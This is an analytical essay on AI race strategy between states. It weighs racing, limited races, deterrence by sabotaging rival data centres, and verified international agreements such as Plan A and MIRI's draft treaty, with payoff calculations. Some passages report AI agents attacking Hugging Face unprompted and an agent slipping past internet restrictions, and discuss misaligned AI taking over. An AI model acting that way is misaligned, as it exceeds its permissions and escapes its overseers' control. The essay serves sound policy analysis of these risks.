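No expert can measure *v* for her, because it depends partly on facts, such as whether the rival would try to rule the world, and partly on how much worse she thinks foreign rule is than her own. If an adviser chose a value for *v* without telling her, it would be making the decision for her.

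The calculation leaves out war, the effect of victory on domestic politics, and any influence her choice might have on the rival. Critics of racing think including these factors would change the answer.

### War and power at home

Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but they argue that a racing state would still have to avoid war, loss of control over the AI and the concentration of power at home.

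A rival with nuclear weapons would have good reason to attack if it believed that a foreign AI project would soon make those weapons useless. It might bomb or hack the project's data centres, hoping that the fighting would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman think better security can't solve this problem. If spies can get into the project, they will steal its work and shrink its lead, but keeping them out may leave the rival seeing force as its only option.

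They consider three ways for a racing state to avoid this danger. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the racing state would have no reason to hurry. The racing state might hide its progress, but the project would need data centres and electricity on a scale that would be hard to hide. Or the rival might think it could still win, but that would make the race very close, and neither side could spare any time for safety.

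Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI could make nuclear war more likely before anyone builds superintelligence. For example, it might help one country find another's missile submarines. A government that believed, even falsely, that an enemy could find its submarines might become ready to launch on an ambiguous warning.

Mateusz points out that the United States did not launch a nuclear strike on Moscow in the 1950s to stop the Soviet Union catching up, and did not strike Pyongyang in the early 2000s. He uses these cases to doubt that America would attack China to protect a lead in AI, but a supporter of racing could also use them to doubt that China would attack first. But neither case involved a threat of permanent subjection. A supporter who insists that losing the race would end a nation's freedom can't easily expect the loser to accept it calmly.

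Suppose that a ruinous war is worth 0 and that only racing could cause one. Racing then remains the better choice until the chance of war reaches about 43% if *v* is 0, or 11% if *v* is 0.5. An adviser would therefore need a good estimate of how the rival's leaders would react. In its 2024 report, the commission says that hardly anyone could now talk Xi Jinping out of a step that risked catastrophic conflict. The commissioners who wanted to beat him to AGI therefore also had reason to fear what he might do if he were losing.

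The next barrier is loss of control. If Katzke and Futerman are right that a leap sudden enough to be decisive would also be the hardest to control, the prime minister can't assume that a high chance of total victory comes with a low risk of disaster. The usual reply is that the rival's race exposes her to the same danger anyway. That reply is strong if the rival is nearly as fast as she is, but much weaker if she is well ahead, because her own laboratory would then face the danger first.

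The last barrier is domestic, because whoever controlled a superintelligence that could defeat foreign armies could probably also overpower their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman worry about a coup by the company, project leader or security officials in charge of it. They think the AI would need principles that overrode its operators' orders, much as soldiers should refuse illegal ones, and that a state in a hurry would be unlikely to work these out in public. They agree with Kuiken that a world led by a democratic America would be better than one led by China or Russia, but they doubt America would still be democratic after winning such a race.

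This lowers the value of winning in the calculation. If the prime minister thinks victory is worth only 0.8 because of what might happen at home, the break-even value of *v* falls from 0.71 to about 0.56. An adviser that served her personally might not count her unchecked power as a drawback.

### Would the rival race anyway?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept for much of their paper that AGI is coming soon, that it could bring world domination, that a nation's security depends on who gets it, and that rivals are racing or will race. They still conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's.

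Much of their argument is about safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, engineers have half as much time to study each generation of AI, or to use it for research, before a more capable and more dangerous one replaces it. The claim that safety researchers need powerful systems is true, but they also need time with them. And tests showing that a new model is unsafe help only if somebody is willing to stop.

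They also argue that a state that solved the control problem would still face other dangers. A small group could use an obedient AI to seize power. Rapid changes could overwhelm institutions one after another, or people could hand over more and more decisions to AI because their competitors were doing so. Legislatures and treaty negotiators work slowly, and better machines won't speed them up much.

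Their payoff tables are less persuasive than these arguments. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, then lower the value of mutual racing because of its dangers and the value of racing alone because it may not bring domination. If the rival holds back, racing and restraint are now worth 3 each, but if the rival races, racing is still worth 1 and restraint 0. In this table, racing is never worse than restraint, so an adviser with any doubt that the rival will hold back would still recommend it. They add that the table may understate the case for restraint, because extinction could be much worse than a rival's domination. Their argument against racing therefore also needs the premise that a state can influence what its rival does.

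They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens, but they think no state is in that situation. Racing persuades the other side that it must race too, and in July 2025 they did not think that a race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many developers were letting anyone download their models. Mateusz, writing earlier that year, thought the Chinese Communist Party mainly wanted useful applications of AI. An adviser in late 2026 would need newer evidence, especially about China. Trump's statements, which Chinese leaders can also read, make it harder to say that Washington isn't racing.

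The prime minister's calculation can include this influence. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 0.8 to her, the rival will certainly race if she does, and it may hold back if she holds back. If *v* is 0, holding back is the better choice once she thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the rival will do the same. If *v* is 0.5, that threshold falls to about 29%. A supporter of racing might reply that the prime minister can't know whether the rival has held back, which is why proposals for an agreement depend so much on verification.

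### Would winning settle anything?

Mateusz separates four claims that supporters of racing tend to run together:

- AI that would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage is possible in principle.
- It would be good for the United States to be the first to have that advantage.
- The United States can build such AI soon enough, in present conditions, to justify the cost.
- Racing to build it is America's best way to make its values prevail, even after other countries have reacted.

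An adviser that serves humanity can't assume that American dominance would be good, though one that serves the American government may. Both have to ask whether a decisive advantage is within reach, which is what Mateusz doubts most. The United States failed to impose the outcome it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq even though it was far stronger than its opponents, and China is much stronger than any of those opponents.

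Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI would be enough for one country to dominate another. If AI advanced through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A big gap would be hard to keep open because a rival could steal the leader's models and stay close behind. They rate AI companies' security in 2025 at only two or three on a five-step scale, where the top step would keep out the best-resourced state hackers.

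Supporters of racing argue that once AI improves itself, the leader could pull away within months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such a rapid rise would also make it more likely that no human would end up in control.

A loyal adviser could still recommend racing without being sure that victory would be decisive. Suppose the prime minister thinks that a rival's victory would be worth 0 if it brought world domination, but 0.9 if it only left her country in second place. With the original probabilities, she should race as long as the chance of domination is above about 22%. This may be the best answer to the sceptics, because few of them would claim to be confident that the chance is lower than that. The calculation assumes that coming first is worth the full 1 even when it isn't decisive. Mateusz thinks an inconclusive race could lead to another Cold War, with proxy wars and AI-controlled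 weapons, and could leave both countries worse off than if neither had raced.

The essayist Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, asks what the winner would do next. If America built AGI a year before China, China would then know that AGI was possible, know more about how to build it, and have strong reason to hurry. America could hack Chinese AI projects on a huge scale, seek approval for air strikes on the Chinese mainland, share the technology to placate China, or enjoy a year of rapid growth while China caught up. Gwern wants supporters of racing to say which of these they have in mind and why they think a government would do it. He compares them to the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who he thinks should have asked what came next when they learned that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious bomb project.

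In a 2024 essay that Mateusz quotes, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies build up a lead in AI, partly by limiting its adversaries' access to advanced chips. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior and share the benefits with countries that joined its side, until its adversaries found it better to accept the same bargain. Mateusz replies that China wasn't far behind and might not depend on foreign chips for long, so the coalition would have little time. The Straits Times reports that by September 2026 Amodei was calling for a coordinated slowdown and talks with authoritarian governments, though he still wanted America to stay ahead.

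Gwern calls it unserious to say that the winner could ask its new AI what to do, and says this is no plan if the only workable options are ones the government already refuses to carry out. A supporter of racing can reasonably hope that a superintelligence would find an option that isn't on Gwern's list. But the prime minister already has a superintelligent adviser, so before she orders the race, she can ask it what she should do once she wins. If its best answer is an attack she would never order, she shouldn't count winning as a 1.

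## The case for a limited race

A prime minister who doubts that victory would settle anything may still refuse to let her rival overtake her, and so choose a limited race. Suppose, in the calculation from the previous section, that a few months of safety work cut the risk of losing control from 30% to 22% and her chance of winning from 80% to 70%. A limited race would then beat both an all-out race and holding back at any value of *v* between about 0.15 and 0.92, which covers most of the opinions she could hold about a rival's victory. But this result depends on the safety work lowering the risk that much, and on her having a few months to do it.

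### Four plans

Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that the United States should build a technological lead over China and then use it to put safety first, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. An AI adviser that agreed with him would first tell the prime minister to widen her lead, most likely by restricting her rival's access to advanced chips. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes two obstacles to this. China could respond by restricting rare earths, which are used in precision-guided missiles and drones, and Chinese companies can rent the best American chips remotely in South-East Asian data centres.

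*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, does not propose slowing anyone down yet. Fist and Khan work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and their main worry is AI that automates AI research. They want the government to specify in advance how much automation is likely to pose severe risks. A company that passed that threshold would get incentives to shift resources from its riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the AI that already exists. An adviser following this plan would first find out what is happening inside the laboratories, because companies disclose most of the relevant information voluntarily or not at all.

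A client who waits for a threshold before slowing down keeps her whole lead until danger is near. But Fist and colleagues also say that automated research could speed up AI with little warning, so a laboratory might pass the threshold before anybody had measured it. They aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm even then, so they recommend only measures that would have little downside, or be useful anyway, if the danger never came.

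In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown that would start sooner, but President Trump rejected it. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI systems have begun to help build their successors, and in the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, without being told to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

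His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. An adviser would start with the evaluators, because a government can require them at home without anyone else's consent. The second step needs the government's help because competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law.

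Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He says a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, but that today's models are worth studying. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for legislation, including a limit on how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI. A company with a significantly more capable new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

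Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy* that the United States should aim to avoid disaster on the way to advanced AI, whoever is ahead, rather than to win the race or slow it. In a RAND (2026) podcast, Mueller compares the race to shooting rapids, where much of the task is to survive and the crew has limited control over the boat's speed.

Frelinger and Mueller took the word "rideout" from nuclear strategy, where it meant being resilient enough to withstand an attack without having to respond at once. In the 1950s many people feared a surprise attack. By the late 1960s both superpowers could be fairly confident that enough of their weapons would survive one, which gave their leaders more time in a crisis. Frelinger and Mueller hope for a similar change in AI. Their adviser would first look for whatever a rival's sudden breakthrough could cripple, then strengthen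 it and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. Falling behind would then be less dangerous, which would weaken one of the main reasons to hurry. This approach would do less to prevent loss of control over AI, since they focus on preventing war between states.

### How much lead there is to spend

Buchanan's and Amodei's arguments both depend on the leading country having time to spare. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American lead at about six and a half months, based on dozens of AI tests. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has said it is six to nine months. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months.

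The lead looks almost negligible by other measures. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, Stanford's AI Index found that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. In *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3% in October.

These figures may be consistent. If the best score on a test rises by 0.5% a month, a 3% gap is a six-month lead. A client deciding how long to pause needs the figure in months, preferably for the abilities that worry her most, such as hacking or AI research.

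Even estimates of the US lead in months depend on what researchers count. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites the research group Epoch AI, which finds that Chinese models are publicly released an average of about seven months after comparable American ones. The article suggests adding about two months, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly.

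Suppose the prime minister believes she is six months ahead of her rival. She keeps two months in reserve, in case the rival has a secret project, and uses the other four for safety. She could do this by pausing development for four months or by continuing at half speed for eight. If her true lead was only three months, she ends up a month behind.

That assumes China would keep advancing at the same speed, but part of its progress comes from following the United States. ChinaTalk relays an estimate from the Institute for Progress that America's leading laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as China's, which alone should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If American companies released fewer new models, Chinese companies would have less to copy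 and might slow down too. The table shows what remains of the lead after a four-month pause.

| True lead before the pause | Rival keeps its speed | Rival slows to half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month behind | 1 month ahead |
| 6 months | 2 months ahead | 4 months ahead |
| 9 months | 5 months ahead | 7 months ahead |

If the prime minister thinks the three leads are equally likely and the rival won't slow down, a four-month pause has a one-in-three chance of leaving her behind. A three-month pause would, at worst, leave her level with the rival. Better still, she could pause for a month at a time and check the rival's latest models before extending the pause. Her adviser should also tell her to protect her own models from theft before she pauses.

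A six-month lead is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants. If the leader kept two months in reserve and the rival progressed at half speed while the leader paused, a six-month lead would allow a pause of eight months, and a nine-month lead would allow one of 14. These figures may be too high, because the rival could keep copying existing American models for a while before it slowed down.

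Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that no American lead will be long enough. Lifland, who works with Daniel Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If he is right, an adviser should tell the client that a limited race can make disaster less likely but can't make her safe.

### What safety costs in speed

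Some safety measures hardly affect the lead. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues this in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He looks at American bills that would make large AI companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He guesses that such tests might cost a company $25 million, while training its next model could cost at least $25 billion. People at AI companies told him that staff time and delays would raise the total to about 1% of training costs. He adds another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits.

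Alexander calculates that these rules would reduce a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8 times. He estimates that a tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, the 2% loss would shorten it by about three to six days. Selling advanced chips freely to China could cut the advantage to about twofold, which on the same scale would shorten the lead by eight to 17 months. A client who wants to protect her lead should therefore be much more concerned about chip sales than about these rules.

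His argument covers rules that barely affect the pace of research, but Amodei's waiting period is meant to slow it. Lifland estimates that a 60 to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He stresses that both figures are highly uncertain.

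A government could also limit computing power itself. If a 16-fold advantage, or four doublings, gives a 13-month lead, each halving of American computing power shortens the American lead by about three and a quarter months. On those numbers, the United States could give up half its computing power and keep roughly half its present lead. A ChinaTalk article similarly concludes that such limits would remove a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

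Alternatively, companies could finish their models but wait longer before releasing them. This would protect the American lead better than the other measures. According to an article in ChinaTalk, it might not shrink the lead over China at all, because Chinese laboratories would have to wait for new models to copy. But it would also do the least to prevent loss of control, because development would continue at the same pace inside American companies, where a dangerous model could already be helping to build the next one.

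### Deterring a bid for dominance

Katzke and Futerman count an attack by a frightened rival among the dangers of racing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the threat of attack could itself keep a race within limits. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it can succeed. A state that expects this has little to gain from making such a bid. Even rivals that didn't fear conquest would have reason to sabotage the project, because they could be destroyed if the state lost control of its AI.

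Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a campaign of sabotage might escalate. Spies first find out what the project is doing. Insiders or hackers then quietly damage the training so that the new model performs worse than its makers expected. If that fails, the rival can openly attack the data centres' cooling or power supplies and, as a last resort, use missiles.

The threat is credible only if the rival can detect the project in time, damage it badly enough to matter, and accept the likely retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues think the first two conditions are realistic, because large data centres are hard to hide and even harder to defend. A state could build them underground, but that would add years of construction and enormous expense.

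Whether a rival would accept the retaliation depends on how it would attack. Suppose a state would lose 100 if the other side came to dominate it, and let *p* be its estimate of the chance that the other side's project will lead to this. An attack sure to stop the project is worth making when 100*p* is greater than the state's own loss from attacking. If that loss is 10 for a covert cyberattack, including the risk of retaliation, the attack is worth making once *p* passes 10%. If it is 60 for a missile strike, because war may follow, *p* must pass 60%.

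Sabotage may also fail. If each attack had only a 50% chance of success, the threshold for the cyberattack would rise to 20%, and the missile strike would never be worthwhile. A threat of sabotage that would do the attacker little harm is therefore easier to believe than a threat of war, but a nervous government is also more likely to carry out the sabotage in response to a false alarm.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes MAIM as an analogue of mutual assured destruction, but the comparison is strained because the timing differs. Under mutual assured destruction, each side can still retaliate after being hit, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival finishes its AI, so a government that waits for certainty may lose its only chance. In the RAND podcast, Frelinger says that the AI race is all about expectations of the future,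 which leaves many possibilities for misunderstanding. A radar operator can see a missile launch, but analysts could argue for months about whether a rival was close to superintelligence.

Mazarr, who advocates mutual restraint, adds that the two sides need to reassure each other. A supporter of MAIM might reply that reassurance works better when each side can stop a rival whose assurances prove false.

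In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They think capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and so want measures that make those threats more stable. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to avoid the danger by not mentioning sabotage, but it doesn't explain how a government would recognise the right moment to act.

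*Superintelligence Strategy* does more to address that problem. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to build data centres away from cities, spell out how they would escalate, and consider AI-assisted inspections. Inspections would reduce false alarms, but they need the rival's cooperation. Hendrycks and colleagues are pessimistic about a moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid. They also reject one state trying to monopolise superintelligence, because they expect this would provoke sabotage.

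An adviser persuaded by MAIM would tell the prime minister to find out which of her projects the rival would consider intolerable, and to stay well short of them. The threat of attack would then limit the race, whatever her own views on safety. But two states could stay below the level that provokes an attack and still lose control of the AI systems they had built.

### Whether a limited race stays limited

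Companies slowed parts of their work several times in 2026, though no treaty or law required it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent slipped past restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

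Later that autumn Anthropic delayed the start of one model's training by six weeks and committed, as an experiment, to waiting 14 days before using new models for AI research. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continued in the meantime, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If Anthropic keeps to the 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress, he expects it to delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

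These episodes count against the claim that nobody in a race can risk slowing down. But OpenAI's pauses followed alarming incidents, and those whose length is known lasted weeks. None of the companies has had to give up first place, which is much harder than giving up a few weeks.

Voluntary limits can also weaken in practice. Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI matched that promise. But Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not giving evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect their intellectual property. Two hostile governments would find it even harder to rely on such promises from each other.

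The race could also speed up again because nobody has said how big a lead is enough. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible". Qian expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulation, because people anxious about China can always find new evidence that it is catching up.

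Sacks, for example, says that because the lead is only six to nine months, "every month counts". By that reasoning, the prime minister could never use a month of the lead to pause. An adviser could guard against this by asking her to write down, before the race gets closer, what size of lead and which warning signs would start a pause. She could still break her own rule, but she would have to do so openly.

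The rival's reaction also matters. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that Amodei asks the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead over China. Beijing may notice the chip controls more than the slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

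The New Indian Express also describes a mathematical model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it. Escaping Subversion requires the laggard to become more afraid of catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply does not increase that fear. An adviser that accepted this result would tell the prime minister to share her evidence of danger with the rival. The newspaper complains that Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

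A country's restraint also depends on what it expects the winner to gain. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants considered how the United States should respond if China reached AGI first. Their views on whether the first country would gain a lasting advantage influenced how seriously they took options that might help American AI but make a crisis more dangerous. A limited race is therefore likely to be least stable when a decisive advantage seems close, which is also when the client most needs time for safety work.

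Lifland would reverse Buchanan's order. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would enter a limited race, resuming development only as fast as it had to to avoid losing, while also trying to slow China down.

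## The case for a verified agreement and stronger defences

An adviser who agreed with Lifland would tell the prime minister to slow down and then try very hard to negotiate. Negotiating requires knowing what to ask for, and the AI Futures Project and MIRI have each worked out a deal in detail. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks a country can also protect itself with better defences, which it can start building before anyone signs an agreement.

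### What both sides stand to lose

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on AI governance lists four catastrophes to avoid: loss of control, misuse of AI by malicious or reckless people, war between great powers, and a society locked into harmful conditions or values. One side might win a race, but loss of control or a nuclear war would ruin both sides.

In the prime minister's original calculation, racing carries a 30% risk that somebody loses control of superintelligence, and she has an 80% chance of winning if nobody does. If each side cares only about its own victory, the race is worth 0.56 to her and 0.14 to her rival, or 0.70 in total. A deal that cut the risk to 10% would leave 0.90 for the two of them to share. Any chance of war makes the race look even worse.

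Signing an agreement isn't enough to secure that gain. If either side could sign, keep racing in secret and win, it would be tempted to, and the other side would know that.

### When cheating pays

Let keeping the deal be worth 0.7 to a state, cheating without getting caught 0.9, and getting caught 0.3. If *d* is the chance that inspectors catch a cheat, then:

- Keeping the deal: 0.7
- Cheating: 0.9(1 − *d*) + 0.3*d* = 0.9 − 0.6*d*

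A state gains by cheating only when *d* is below one third. Inspectors who miss half of all hidden projects would still deter cheating, because it would then be worth 0.6. A state that expects its rival to work this out can hold back without trusting the rival's good intentions.

The one-third figure depends on the other numbers, as the next table shows.

| Change | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
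| None | 33% |
| Getting caught is worth 0, not 0.3 | 22% |
| Getting caught is worth 0.6, not 0.3 | 67% |
| Undetected cheating is worth 1, not 0.9 | 43% |
| Inspectors wrongly accuse one honest state in ten | 40% |

Punishment matters as much as inspection. If cheats risk little more than the end of the deal, inspectors have to catch two thirds of them. False accusations also do damage, because an honest state that may face punishment anyway has less reason to stay honest. (In the last row, keeping the deal is worth only 0.66.)

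The longer a hidden project takes, the more likely inspectors are to find it before it is finished. If they have a 10% chance of finding it each year, they have a 27% chance over three years and a 65% chance over ten. A deal that slows cheating is therefore easier to enforce, even if it can't prevent cheating entirely.

### Plan A

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project published its plan, *AI 2040*. Like *AI 2027*, it is a year-by-year story, but the team offers it as a recommendation. In the story, the plan delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the story, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that, under its rules, the American government makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves as they naturally would, which includes trying to thwart America when they have a reason to.

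In 2029 the President proposes a deal and China accepts. Alexander thinks China's acceptance is believable because its leaders would share American fears about the speed of change, and because they would be losing the race and so would gain from an enforced tie.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the first year of the deal. Companies that have bought computing power equal to more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips declare their large purchases and sales, and smaller owners later do the same. Each government sends inspectors to the other's data centres. All new training stops, though companies can keep running their existing models. Both sides install devices that show whether anyone is training a new one.

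About 1% of the computing power sold has no traceable owner. Analysts find half of that in satellite images, and the two governments offer cash and amnesty to people who report the rest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several tools for checking future AI agreements. The images can show that a data centre exists, but only devices or inspectors inside can show what its chips are doing.

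According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the first checking equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Alexander says engineers would need one or two years to prepare it. If he is right, a government that hopes to sign an agreement in 2029 should start funding the work by 2027.

AI research restarts in 2030 under both countries' supervision. Companies publish how they train their models, but customers' conversations stay private. Each country regulates its own companies, and the two raise the permitted capability level together. In 2035 they stop at AI that matches the best human experts in every field, then use large numbers of these AIs to work out how to control smarter AI. If the work fails, the pause can continue indefinitely.

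The deal creates a new danger because the world's stock of chips keeps growing while the deal lasts. Kokotajlo estimates that if it collapsed, the countries might resume the race with ten or even 100 times as much computing power as when they stopped, and the race would go even faster. So Plan A includes a way to destroy the chips built since the deal began. Each side could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or each could build its new data centres where the other can easily reach them, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada.

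If the deal failed, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy them first. China could do the same to the American ones in Mongolia. The team hopes this would destroy machines without killing anyone. It would be more orderly than the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect, because both sides would agree on the targets beforehand, but one nuclear power would still be attacking another's property during a crisis.

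### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a longer halt, possibly lasting decades. The researchers, who work at MIRI, think nobody knows how to align advanced AI, so they don't consider it safe to approach superintelligence at any speed.

The draft agreement bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. The upper limit is low enough to rule out training DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, which took about four times as much computation. People could keep using existing models but couldn't train new ones on that scale.

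Nobody could keep chips worth more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the upper limit. Reaching it in three months would take around 320 chips, costing $10 million, which a government could probably hide. But training a model at 100 times the limit within a year would take about 8,000 chips, costing $250 million, and would be much easier to notice. The limit is low enough that some cheating could go unnoticed before it became dangerous.

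Washington and Beijing would run the agreement through an Executive Council, as its first members. Scher and colleagues want each government to be free to investigate the other, so that neither has to trust an international agency. Intelligence services would look for hidden chips using sales records, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers, and inspectors would have constant access to known chips. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposal, Scher mentions punishing a violator with sanctions and the destruction of its infrastructure.

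| | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | A shared ceiling that rises over time | A fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which members can change |
| AI research | Allowed, in public | Banned if it leads toward superintelligence or makes cheating easier |
| Inspectors | Each side checks the other | Each side checks the other, and the coalition checks everyone else |
| Response to a breach | Destroy the chips built since the deal | Sanctions, or destruction of infrastructure |
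| Length | About ten years, longer if needed | As long as safety requires, perhaps decades |

The two teams disagree most about research. Better algorithms let people train the same AI with fewer chips, so research gradually weakens any limit on chips. Scher and colleagues would ban the research, which means policing what scientists think about and publish. The AI Futures Project would let scientists continue in public, where outsiders could spot dangerous methods and hidden loyalties. It would also steer progress toward larger training runs, because a government can't recall an algorithm the way it can switch off a data centre.

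They also disagree about how long a deal can last. Alexander points out that the American-Russian nuclear treaties START and New START lasted a few decades, until New START expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. He wants to benefit from an AI deal within a decade or two. MIRI's agreement might have to outlast any of these treaties, and it would offer its members fewer rewards for staying in.

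### Plans B, C, D and S

The AI Futures Project compared Plan A with other things an American president might do. The next table gives the figures as Hamamoto reports them. Lifland made the estimates in the third and fourth columns, assuming the government starts on the plan in early 2029. The last column shows the range of opinion among five of the plan's six authors.

| Plan | What the United States does | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
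|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with other countries | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI and spends the extra lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Regulates its own companies to buy time | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Races at close to full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S | Halts progress for at least a few years | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

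An adviser who accepted these numbers and wanted above all to avoid an AI takeover would recommend Plan A and expect the client to choose Plan D. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. The 80,000 Hours interview gives slightly higher odds, 5–20%, that Plan A "or something like it" will happen, perhaps because the wording is looser. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A, and compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

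*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites another of the team's estimates, a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. If Lifland's 72% applied only to deals that survived, and every broken deal ended as badly as Plan D, the average chance of avoiding a takeover would be about 49%. That is level with Plan B and nearly twice the chance under an immediate race. The average would be lower if the race after a broken deal were more dangerous than Plan D, which the plan to destroy chips is meant to prevent.

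Plan C fails in the story because the talks produce no agreement. China insists on checking American compliance for itself, but the United States refuses to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. Under Plan A, the United States lets them in. The technology for checking is much the same in both, so the plans differ mostly in the President's willingness to use it.

The team has some sympathy for Plan S but thinks an indefinite halt would be unstable and hard to win support for. Nate Soares of MIRI prefers Plan S. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz quotes him as doubting that Plan A would work as written, because humans working with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and press ahead. Soares thinks, though, that attempting Plan A might produce evidence alarming enough to make world leaders switch to a full stop.

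### Defences that need no treaty

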